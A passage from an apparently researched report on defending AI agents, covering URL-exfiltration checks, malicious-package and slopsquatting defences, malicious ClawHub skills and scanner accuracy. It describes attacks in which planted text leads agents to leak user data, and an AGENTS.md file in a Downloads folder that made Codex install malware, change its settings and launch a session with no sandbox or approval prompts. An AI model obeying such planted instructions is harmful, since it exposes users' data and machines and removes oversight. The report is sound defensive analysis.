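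Pages that change after the check also affect this test less than they affect a reputation lookup. A website can replace its article with something malicious, but that doesn't put the user's data into a URL that was already public.

### When the URL does not match

OpenAI treats a URL without a match as unverified. Either the system tells the agent to try a different website, or the user gets a warning before the link opens. The warning shows the URL and a note that the address may include information from the conversation. According to OpenAI's March post, the safeguard, called Safe Url, also covers navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in its Deep Research tool.

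The March post describes Safe Url as designed to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. The index test provides only indirect evidence of this, because a URL may fail just because the crawler hasn't reached it. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation for every link on those sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*.

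A URL can contain personal data without being an attack. The same help page gives the example of a user who asks where to buy cars nearby. ChatGPT knows that the user lives in London and offers a link to a car-search page for London. Opening the link gives the search company the user's location, which may be what the user wants. If the URL in the warning is readable, the user can judge whether to share that information, but many real URLs contain long codes that users can't interpret.

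OpenAI criticised trusted-site lists for causing too many warnings, but its own test could also cause too many. OpenAI doesn't report in either post how often harmless links fail the test. Telling the agent to look elsewhere when a link fails means fewer warnings, but the agent may then miss the best source without the user knowing.

### Three addresses under both tests

The table shows the results of a reputation lookup and the public-index test for three invented URLs, assuming that Google has listed none of them as a threat and that OpenAI's crawler has recorded only the article.

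| Invented URL | Reputation lookup | Public-index test |
|---|---|---|
| Known article: `news.example/2024/flood-report` | Passes | Match; the agent fetches it |
| Personalised link: `cars.example/search?postcode=LS14&budget=9150` | Passes | No match; the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning |
| New page on a reputable domain: `code.example/new-project/setup` | Passes | No match; same result as above |

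The tests agree about the article. It could still contain a false claim or a prompt injection that someone added last night.

The lookup and the index test give different results for the personalised link because the lookup checks whether the site is known to be dangerous and ignores the postcode and budget in the URL. `cars.example` might be an honest business. If it were a malicious site registered that morning, the lookup would probably still pass it, while the index test would give the user a chance to stop the request.

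The setup page contains no private data, so the index test has raised a false alarm if leakage is the only concern. The delay might still be useful, since nobody may have examined such a new page, but a missing index entry is no evidence of malware. Passing the lookup isn't strong evidence of safety either, because if `code.example` is on Google's list of probably harmless sites, the lookup checks only the threat lists stored on the computer.

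If the user had typed the setup page's URL into the chat, ChatGPT would have treated it as safe for that session, as Embrace The Red understands the system. That makes sense for preventing data leaks, because the user chose what the URL contains, rather than a manipulated agent. But it is weak evidence that the page itself is safe, since people also paste in links from phishing emails.

The two tests can also give the opposite results. If a phishing page has been online for a month and both Google and OpenAI's crawler have found it, the lookup returns UNSAFE, but the URL matches the public index. A guard against both dangers therefore has to run both tests and block the request if either one fails.

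### Remaining leakage and stricter rules

OpenAI's paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* describes the safeguard in more detail and, according to the blog Embrace The Red, acknowledges that some leakage remains possible. The blog calls the safeguard a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but says small amounts of information can still leak. It suggests reusing recently fetched pages so that the agent contacts websites less often. It also warns that a good check protects only the products whose developers use it. For example, OpenAI's earlier check was once missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

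According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude instead opens only the exact URLs that the user has typed or that Anthropic's search tool has returned. The rule depends on how a URL entered the conversation, not on whether a crawler has seen it. The tool can therefore open a new page that appears in the search results, but not an old public article if the user hasn't typed its URL and the search didn't find it. The personalised car link would fail if Claude had composed it.

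The tool had also been allowed to follow links within pages it had fetched. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that this exception could leak a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic removed the exception and said it had already found the problem itself. The narrower rule makes ordinary research harder, because an agent often finds its next source through a link on the page it is reading. By then OpenAI had also begun offering Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing network requests to help prevent a prompt injection from sending data out.

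### What OpenAI's guarantee leaves out

OpenAI says the safeguard is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL when it fetches something. It doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that the site won't try to manipulate the user, or that the page contains no harmful instructions. OpenAI uses it alongside training against prompt injection, monitoring and other controls. Data could also leak in ways the URL test doesn't cover, such as through an email the agent sends or a form it submits.

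The same limit applies when an agent downloads software. In the earlier example of an agent setting up a project, the installer's URL is probably public, because the project's web page links to it. If the crawler has recorded that link, the agent can fetch the installer automatically, and the URL reveals nothing from the conversation. But the match is no evidence of what the installer will do when the agent runs it.

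## Checking software packages before an agent installs them

A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers publish on a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Its web address is public as soon as someone uploads it, so checking whether the address appears in a public index is of little use. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can upload a package, and that neither npm nor PyPI reviews a newcomer's first upload.

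### What an install command sets off

When an agent runs `npm install`, npm works out which other packages the requested one needs, downloads them all and runs any installation scripts they declare. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, note that these scripts run with the user's full privileges before any program has used the package. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare such scripts, but installing the average package means implicitly trusting 79 others, and a malicious script in any of them can compromise the machine.

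Python packages can also run code during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a search of PyPI that found 219 malicious packages. Most ran their payload at installation, while 4.2% ran it only when a program imported the package. Turning off installation scripts therefore blocks a common way for malicious code to run, but the code is still installed and could run later.

The agent often doesn't choose the version either. A project file may ask for `^1.0.0`, which accepts any later compatible release, so the same command can install different code an hour later. A lock file prevents this. It also stores hashes, so later installations fail if the downloaded bytes have changed, but the first installation has no stored hashes to compare with.

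### Packages that language models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. But someone who notices that models keep inventing the same name can publish malware under it, an attack known as slopsquatting. Checking that the package exists won't catch this attack, because the attacker has already registered the name.

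Spracklen and colleagues presented the best-known measurement of invented package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. As Churilov describes it, they gave 16 models from 2023 and 2024 two sets of programming questions, one from the forum Stack Overflow and one written by a language model, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names were each produced by only one model.

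In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best commercial model of 2024 had a rate of 3.6%, so the leading models had hardly improved, but the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the others.

These figures come from a November 2026 correction, which lowered each model's rate by about a fifth after every name was checked against the live registries. The largest error was counting correct code as containing invented package names, because a Python package's name can differ from the name used to import it. A guard that reads package names from import lines would raise false alarms for the same reason.

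All five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names had an owner about six months later, but at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

Small models invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models did not exist. Giving the models retrieved package information cut this to 11.5%. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that, on questions from real users, newer models invented fewer packages than older ones and mostly made one-off mistakes, which an attacker can't easily predict. Its results are hard to compare with Churilov's because it used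 only questions whose original answers had contained vulnerable code.

Churilov's models also worked without tools. An agent that gets an error from npm can look for the right name, which should reduce the problem, but it gets no error if the invented name is already registered. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names invented by small models running on the user's computer already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or look-alikes.

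### Age, look-alike names and known malware

Sage also flags very new packages, but a package's age can mislead because an attacker who takes over an old, respected package can publish a new version under the same name. The guard needs the publication time of the exact version the package manager will install, both for the package the agent named and for its dependencies.

Edit distance is a common measure for detecting look-alike package names. It counts the single-character additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one name into another. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, compares each package's name with those of the 5,000 most popular packages. It flags names a short edit distance away and names with two letters swapped, such as `reuqests` for `requests`.

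Limiting the comparison to popular packages matters because npm and PyPI together hold about five million names. Of Churilov's 104 shared invented names, 54 were one edit away from a registered package and 81 were within two, so a check against every name would flag a lot of harmless software. Comparing spellings also addresses only part of the problem. Guo and colleagues cite a survey of 1,232 attacks that identifies 13 ways to confuse people about names. They list dependency confusion as a separate kind of attack, in which the attacker publishes a package with exactly the same name as a company's internal one.

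A guard can also look up the package in a list of known malware. OSV, a public database, lists malicious releases by name and version number. Such a list remains useful after a registry deletes the malware, because other servers keep copies. *Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on servers that mirror PyPI.

### What the code does: GuardDog 3.0

GuardDog checks a package's code and registry details without running anything. Earlier versions listed every suspicious pattern they found and left the user to interpret the results. Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) explains that many of the old rules fitted particular pieces of malware too closely and missed new ones. In June 2026 the company rewrote the rules in YARA, a pattern language for describing malware, and added an overall score.

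Some of the new rules detect capabilities, such as making network connections or reading the clipboard. Others detect threat indicators, such as a suspicious domain or the name of a file that holds passwords. Most useful software has some of these capabilities, so GuardDog rates a package as high risk only if the same file contains both a capability and a threat indicator, according to the project's PyPI page, *GuardDog*.

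GuardDog then estimates how likely the package is to be malicious, using four factors:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severity of the worst risk found | 30% |
| How specific the matched code is to malware | 30% |
| How many stages of an attack are present, from first access to sending data out | 20% |
| Sophistication of the attack | 20% |

A score below 5 out of 10 means low risk, 5 to 7 is suspicious, and anything above 7 is probably malicious. A guard could translate these bands into "allow", "ask" and "deny".

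Suppose GuardDog rates each factor from 0 to 10 and takes the weighted average. A package with 9 for severity, 8 for specificity, 3 for attack stages and 2 for sophistication scores 6.1, which would lead to a question. If the scanner also finds code that sends the stolen passwords away, and the attack-stage rating rises to 10, the score becomes 7.5 and the guard blocks the package. Unlike Sage, this method adds up several pieces of evidence.

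Outsiders reported flaws in GuardDog that could let a specially made package read files or run code on the computer scanning it. Version 3.0 therefore unpacks and scans packages in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and limited access to files.

In Datadog's examples, the new version gives a score of 0 to the popular library React and 10 to a compromised release of the Python library LiteLLM. The LiteLLM sample comes from Datadog's own malware collection, so this is more a demonstration than a test. Datadog also runs a nightly evaluation on that collection, which contains more than 27,000 packages. It groups near-duplicates before sampling because one much-copied attack could otherwise dominate the result.

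Guo and colleagues independently tested an older version of GuardDog, along with ten other detectors, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. GuardDog caught 89.92% of the malware, and 96.99% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. The harmless packages were popular, and popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than average. But the researchers used GuardDog and one other scanner to find the suspicious code that their experts then judged, which may have favoured GuardDog. The older version also used different rules, so these figures may not hold for version 3.0.

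In practice far fewer than half of all packages are malicious, so most alarms from a detector with a 2.5% false-positive rate would be false. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a different detector, which its developers ran on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or nearly 2,500 a day. It found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised 2 false alarms a day. At a 2.5% false-positive rate, the same uploads would produce about 60 false alarms a day. A company that checks only the packages it uses can tolerate a much higher rate. When the developers tuned their detector to a 10% false-positive rate for a firm with 1,596 packages, the firm's security team had to examine 1.24 false alarms a day.

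### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, stops the package manager from installing any version published less than a set time ago. Yarn and pnpm, two alternatives to npm, added the setting in September 2025, and npm added it in February 2026. Because the package manager enforces the wait, it can also cover dependencies that aren't named in the agent's command.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the best evidence for waiting before installing a new release. It reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an earlier review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten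 attacks had a window of less than a week.

Many organisations install new releases well inside that window. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package version within a day of its release. Axios is a JavaScript library with over 100 million weekly downloads. In March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of it, which went undiscovered for about three hours.

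Since version 11, pnpm has by default waited until a package version is one day old before installing it, but if no version is old enough, it installs a newer one anyway. In recent releases, this exception doesn't apply if the user sets the waiting period explicitly.

Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional pnpm rule that checks how each version reached the registry. Some projects publish through an automated build that leaves a signed record of where the release came from. The rule refuses a version whose record is weaker than that of an earlier version. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but in 15 of those cases the attackers had enough access to have passed the check. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of those blocks.

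### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The attacker exploited weaknesses in the project's automated build and did not need to steal a password. When someone installed an affected version, the malware collected login keys and cloud credentials, then tried to spread through other packages the victim maintained.

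The timeline below is based mainly on the account by TanStack's Tanner Linsley, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, and on Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:20 | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 19:21 | The malware runs on build machines at Grafana Labs, a software company |
| 19:26 | The second and last batch appears |
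| About 19:50 | An outside researcher posts an analysis and alerts npm |
| About 21:00 | TanStack starts marking the versions as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't stop installation |
| 22:13 to 23:55 | npm removes the files |
| 23:39 | OSV publishes its malware record for one of the packages, `@tanstack/history` |

Suppose an agent had installed `@tanstack/history` at 19:21. The package existed, its name was correct and long established, and no malware list mentioned it. A check of the publisher would also have found nothing wrong, because the release came from the project's real publishing identity. OSV's *MAL-2026-3463* (2026), which lists the version as malware, appeared 4 hours and 19 minutes after the release.

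A code scanner had more evidence to examine, because the package contained a 2.3-megabyte disguised script that stole credentials and sent them out, the kinds of behaviour GuardDog looks for. But the code that launched the script came from GitHub, through an extra dependency, so a scanner that read only the files on npm would have found the script but not its launch code. GuardDog 3.0 came out more than six weeks after the attack.

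A waiting period of even five hours would have protected users without any of this evidence, because npm had removed the files by then. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company had been introducing waiting periods since the axios attack, but two employees' computers did not yet have the new settings. The malware reached both and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine, so the company replaced the certificates and Mac users had to update their apps. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download.

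A public warning came within half an hour, but that was too late for Grafana Labs. The company replaced the credentials it knew the malware had taken but missed one. An intruder used the missed credential to copy the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

### When waiting fails or costs too much

A waiting period works only if someone finds the malware before the wait ends. The TanStack attack was unusually easy to notice because the malware broke the project's tests, and Linsley writes that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their malware as more people adopt waiting periods. Waiting also protects less against obscure look-alike packages, which few people examine. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* describes 219 malicious packages that users downloaded 39,420 times in three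 months.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that those who wait rely on less careful people to install the new version, suffer the attack and raise the alarm, and that the scheme can't work if everyone waits. This is partly right, since some malware looks harmless until it runs on a victim's computer, and scanners would miss it. But researchers and automated scanners can examine a new release without falling victim to it. An outside security researcher spotted the TanStack attack, and the PyPI detector above examined uploads whether or not anyone had installed them. If everyone waited a day, these scanners would have a day to work before most users were exposed.

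A waiting period also delays security fixes, which is the more practical problem. On 29 April 2026, the developers of uuid, a JavaScript library, released a fix for a vulnerability in three of its older version lines. A strict seven-day wait would have blocked those releases until 6 May, while anyone could have learned about the vulnerability from the announcement.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, waits three days by default before proposing ordinary updates, but GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says the wait does not apply to security updates. An agent's package manager could make similar exceptions, preferably based on a published security advisory that names the fixed version rather than on the package's own release notes, which an attacker may have written. Santos-Grueiro recommends exempting only the exact version that someone has reviewed. Exempting all of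 axios to let through a blocked release from its maintainers would also have let through the attacker's next release.

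## Checking skills, plug-ins and instruction files

A skill can do harm through its written instructions alone, whereas an npm package does harm only when its code runs. The agent follows the skill's instructions using its own access to files, accounts and the shell. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill needs no software flaw, since the agent can act through accounts the user has already logged in to.

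### What a scanner can examine

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent loads the full instructions when the description seems useful for the task (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026).

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets. Its last step has the agent upload the user's file to an outside server, supposedly to validate it. The skill's folder needs no malicious code for this to work, and many legitimate skills also upload files.

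Most skills contain no scripts, so a scanner that checks only code has nothing to examine in them. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and in 12% to 16% of those from three other sources.

Plug-ins, MCP servers and instruction files raise similar problems:

| Component | Contents | What a scanner can examine | What it may be unable to check |
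|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes with scripts and documents | All the text and code in the folder | Programs that the instructions link to |
| Plug-in | Code that extends the agent program | The code, the permissions it requests and the packages it depends on | Code that the plug-in downloads later |
| MCP server | A program and written descriptions of its tools | The descriptions, and the program if it runs on the user's computer | A program on someone else's computer |
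| Instruction file | Text that the agent program loads from a folder | The text | Who wrote it and whether the user knows about it |

Plug-ins are closest to ordinary software. When ClawHub audited the Sage plug-in, its scanners could follow data through the code to an outgoing request. An MCP server needs checks on both its code and its tool descriptions, because the agent reads the descriptions and may treat them as instructions. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research on malicious descriptions and on servers that change their descriptions after the user has approved them.

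### The malicious skills on ClawHub

*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 3 February that the security company Koi had checked every skill on the registry and found 341 malicious ones. Gen and the security company Snyk published their own counts that month. The last row of the table below comes from ClawHub's automated verdicts, which Koc and colleagues collected in May.

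| Team | Date (2026) | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | By 3 February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 | Under 7.7% |
| Gen | Reported 19 February | About 400 | About 3,300, implied by the share | 12% |
| Snyk | By 26 February | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% |

Gen's figure agrees well with Koi's first count. Koi's second count is more than twice as high, but the share of malicious skills fell because the registry had nearly quadrupled. Snyk counted a skill only if people had confirmed a malicious payload in its written instructions. It also found at least one critical security problem, a much broader category, in 13.4% of the skills. The May figure covers only skills that were still public, so it leaves out any that ClawHub had already removed. Unit 42 also cites an estimate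 by the antivirus company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed in early February were malicious.

These counts overstate the number of separate attacks. Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills it found to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from another collection of 703 skills labelled malicious, 193 remained, and they could confirm only 148 of those as malicious.

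The ClawHavoc skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers, software updaters and other add-ons. Their instructions required the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Outside the ClawHavoc campaign, two skills contained working code for a prediction market along with a hidden command that gave an attacker control of the computer, and another sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

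### How ClawHub responded

The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February that ClawHub had begun scanning all published skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines. OpenClaw described the process as follows:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into an archive in a fixed way and computes its hash.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database.
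3. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of that archive, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model examines the instructions and scripts for dangerous behaviour.
4. ClawHub approves a skill judged benign, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

The language model matters because antivirus signatures can't catch a harmful request written in ordinary English. OpenClaw acknowledged this limit and told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. At first the scan ran in the background after publication, so a user could have installed a new skill before the scan finished. The process Koc and colleagues described in June checks a skill before it enters the catalogue.

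By then ClawHub was basing its verdict on its own review, called ClawScan, and treating VirusTotal's results as supporting information. As of late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* no longer lists VirusTotal as part of the audit. ClawScan now draws on two other scanners, Tencent's A.I.G. and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. ClawHub also follows a fail-closed rule, rejecting skills that contain a file type A.I.G. can't inspect.

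ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested permissions and contents are consistent. ClawHub judges how much damage a skill could do separately from whether anything about it looks wrong. For example, a skill that publishes blog posts needs access to the user's blog, so ClawHub can rate its risk as medium without calling it malicious.

### How often scanners agree

Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry, Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. Of the flagged skills, 72% were flagged by just one scanner.

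Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, found a similar pattern on ClawHub. VirusTotal flagged 7.8% of skills, a set of code-pattern rules flagged 6.6%, and SkillSpector flagged 48.7%. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. The researchers argue that the scanners' results differ because they check for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of those, but it flagged three-quarters of the skills that ClawHub judged suspicious, often because they had broad permissions or no explanation of what they did.

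This is a good reason to use more than one scanner, but it doesn't show that the individual warnings are right. ClawHub's verdicts came almost entirely from a language model, so comparing scanners with them measures agreement, not accuracy. A scanner that flags nearly half of a registry also does little to help users choose what to install.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether the surrounding project could explain some of the alarms. They had a language model compare 2,887 flagged skills with the code and documentation in their GitHub projects. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two reviewers then checked 18 projects by hand and judged all of them benign.

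The 0.52% figure probably understates the remaining risk. It counts only skills whose project itself looked suspicious, while another 4.2% of the flagged skills had a weak connection to their project or came from an immature one. The analysis also used only short extracts, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. It excluded ClawHub skills because they had no GitHub project to compare with, so the result provides little evidence about the registry where ClawHavoc appeared.

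### Misses and false alarms

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They manually checked the labels of skills collected from real registries and kept the original labels for skills that other researchers had built as tests. The table shows some of their results.

| Scanner | Method | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rule engine | Fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
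| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Fixed rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| A.I.G. | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

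The first row covers only ClawHub's rule engine, which is one part of its review, and the researchers didn't count its "suspicious" verdicts as blocks. With a language model added, the Cisco and NVIDIA scanners missed far fewer malicious skills. In one collection whose attacks were written mainly in ordinary language, Cisco's rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills on their own and 96.8% when combined with Qwen3.6.

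A more expensive model didn't necessarily improve the skill-vetter scan. GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills than Qwen3.6 but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones, and it cost 51 cents per skill, compared with about a tenth of a cent for Qwen3.6.

At these rates, the share of a scanner's alarms that are correct depends on how many skills are malicious. Suppose a registry uses skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, and 12% of its skills are malicious, as in early February. Of 1,000 skills, the scanner would block about 112 malicious and 55 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. At the 0.3% share from May, it would block about 3 malicious and 63 harmless ones, so 4% of its alarms would be correct.

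Results for the same scanner also vary a lot between studies. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner caught 10 of 65 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 13 harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. The second study counted the scanner's alerts and set its own threshold for calling a skill malicious. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted as a detection.

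*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined skills from many earlier collections and kept some of the collections aside for testing. On the test collections, two existing scanners caught 0% and 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 0.55% and 1.1% of the harmless ones. A third caught 25.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers also trained a detector on the other collections. It caught 95.6% of the malicious test skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It did much better when its training and test skills came from the same collections, probably because it had learned the style of each collection as well as signs of an attack.

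### Why the scanners make mistakes

Access to credentials or local settings was the most common cause of false alarms in Yang and colleagues' study, accounting for 36% of the findings they examined. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because the skill sent an access key to a website. The website belonged to the phone service that had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login.

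Rule-based scanners' misses mostly came from failing to find the payload. Scanners with language models usually found it but then rated it as minor or dismissed it, which caused 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 cases, skill-vetter detected malicious instructions but let them through because the folder contained no code to carry them out. This is a serious mistake because the agent that reads the instructions can carry them out itself.

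The researchers then rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these errors. When GPT-5.4 used the new instructions on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills it had not seen before, its average misses fell from 10.7 to 6.3 and its false alarms from 66.3 to 8.7. On a separate set of 154 malicious skills, however, Qwen3.6's average misses rose from 109 to 114.

### When an installation instruction is an attack

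Like a lot of legitimate documentation, the ClawHavoc skills included instructions to install something else first. Scanners make mistakes in both directions. SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing developer software, because someone could compromise the download site. Cisco's scanner, using the model DeepSeek-V4, passed a malicious video summariser because the model misclassified the fake prerequisite as an ordinary setup step.

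An installation instruction is an attack if its author intends it to install harmful software on the user's computer. A scanner can rarely determine this from the instruction alone, because the answer depends on what the program does and what the author knows about it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the setup command is weak evidence unless the scanner can also inspect the code that the command installs.

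ClawHub's test of whether the parts fit together helps with some of these cases. It makes sense for a phone service's skill to install that service's own program, but much less sense for a video summariser to require an unrelated program from an unknown publisher. But an attacker can choose a plausible program, and honest developers often describe their skills badly. Of the findings that a harmless skill's behaviour didn't match its description, 43% identified a real mismatch, such as a skill asking for broader permissions than it needed.

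A user who installs a skill wants the agent to follow it, but only for the skill's stated purpose. Installing a weather skill, for example, doesn't give its author permission to read the user's passwords. A.I.G. did not apply this limit in one case, where it dismissed a prompt injection because it treated everything in SKILL.md as trusted instructions.

The scanner should therefore report an unexamined download as a reason for caution. A guard should check the program itself when the agent tries to fetch it. If the program is an npm package, the guard can use the known-malware lists, code scans and waiting periods from the previous section.

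### Changes after the scan

A hash of the whole skill shows whether anyone has changed its files since the scan. ClawHub computes one for each release, and an agent program could compare it with a hash of the copy on the user's computer before loading the skill. The hash can't distinguish a malicious change from a spelling correction, so each new version needs another scan. The hash also doesn't cover programs that the skill downloads or an MCP server on someone else's computer.

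Hashes are more useful when the registry keeps its own copy of each skill. ClawHub does, but Holzbauer and colleagues found that Skills.sh and another registry, SkillsDirectory, sent users to the skill authors' GitHub projects. They identified 121 skills in seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over. The most popular had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and advised the registries to distribute the skills directly.

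Rescanning can find malware that nobody recognised at first. If a skill's files haven't changed, a new verdict from a virus scanner usually means the scanner has improved, but a language model's verdict may just vary from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3.6 to run four scanners three times each on the same skills. On one set of 129 skills from real registries, A.I.G. gave inconsistent verdicts for 64.3% and SkillSpector for 57.4%. The overall scores were much steadier because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

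A registry that rescans every day should store the skill's hash and the scanner's version with each verdict. If neither has changed, a new alarm is a reason for a person to review the skill, but the registry has little reason to remove an earlier warning just because the skill now passes. ClawHub can lift a restriction after it confirms a false alarm.

Blocking new downloads doesn't remove a skill that people have already installed. Koi released a tool, Clawdex, that checks skills against Koi's list of malicious ones, both before and after installation.

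### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

Instruction files don't go through a registry. AGENTS.md is a plain text file in which a project's developers tell agents how to work on the project, for instance which tests to run. Codex and Cursor read it. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read it since September if the folder has no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's own instruction file.

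On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Someone had started a coding agent there, and the agent was following the file. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that it asked the agent to do three things:

- install `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious
- change Codex's settings, so that the attack would also affect later sessions in other folders
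- start a second Codex session without approval prompts or a sandbox

Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says its software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran. The software recognised the package, not the instruction file. A new malicious package would not have matched the record that identified this one, although a guard might still have flagged the changed settings or the session without safeguards. npm has since removed the original package.

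Nobody knows how the file reached the computer. Forever showed one possible route in a demonstration, but it has no evidence that an attacker used that route here. It is also unclear what the package would have done there. David notes that the malware campaign behind the package targets Windows, while the instruction file used a macOS program to install the package.

Forever then tested the file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the malware, and the researchers ran the real package only once. For Claude Code, they wrote a different file, which exposed a login token in about half of the tests. Forever says Claude was harder to fool, but the two rates come from different attacks and can't be compared directly.

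Forever also reports that about half of its customers run agents in their Downloads folders. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there. These figures come from users of one security product, and David could not check them independently.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. This is Forever's opinion, not a reply from either company. Forever is right that the agent was working as designed, but the design could change. Codex could ask the user to review any new or changed instruction file, as it already does for hooks.

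This would have given the Downloads user a chance to notice a file that nobody remembered adding. It would be more annoying in a shared project, where colleagues may edit AGENTS.md every week. The program could ask less often in a known project's folders and refuse by default to load instruction files from Downloads. Until it does, David advises against starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user doesn't control.

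## Checking model files that can run code when loaded

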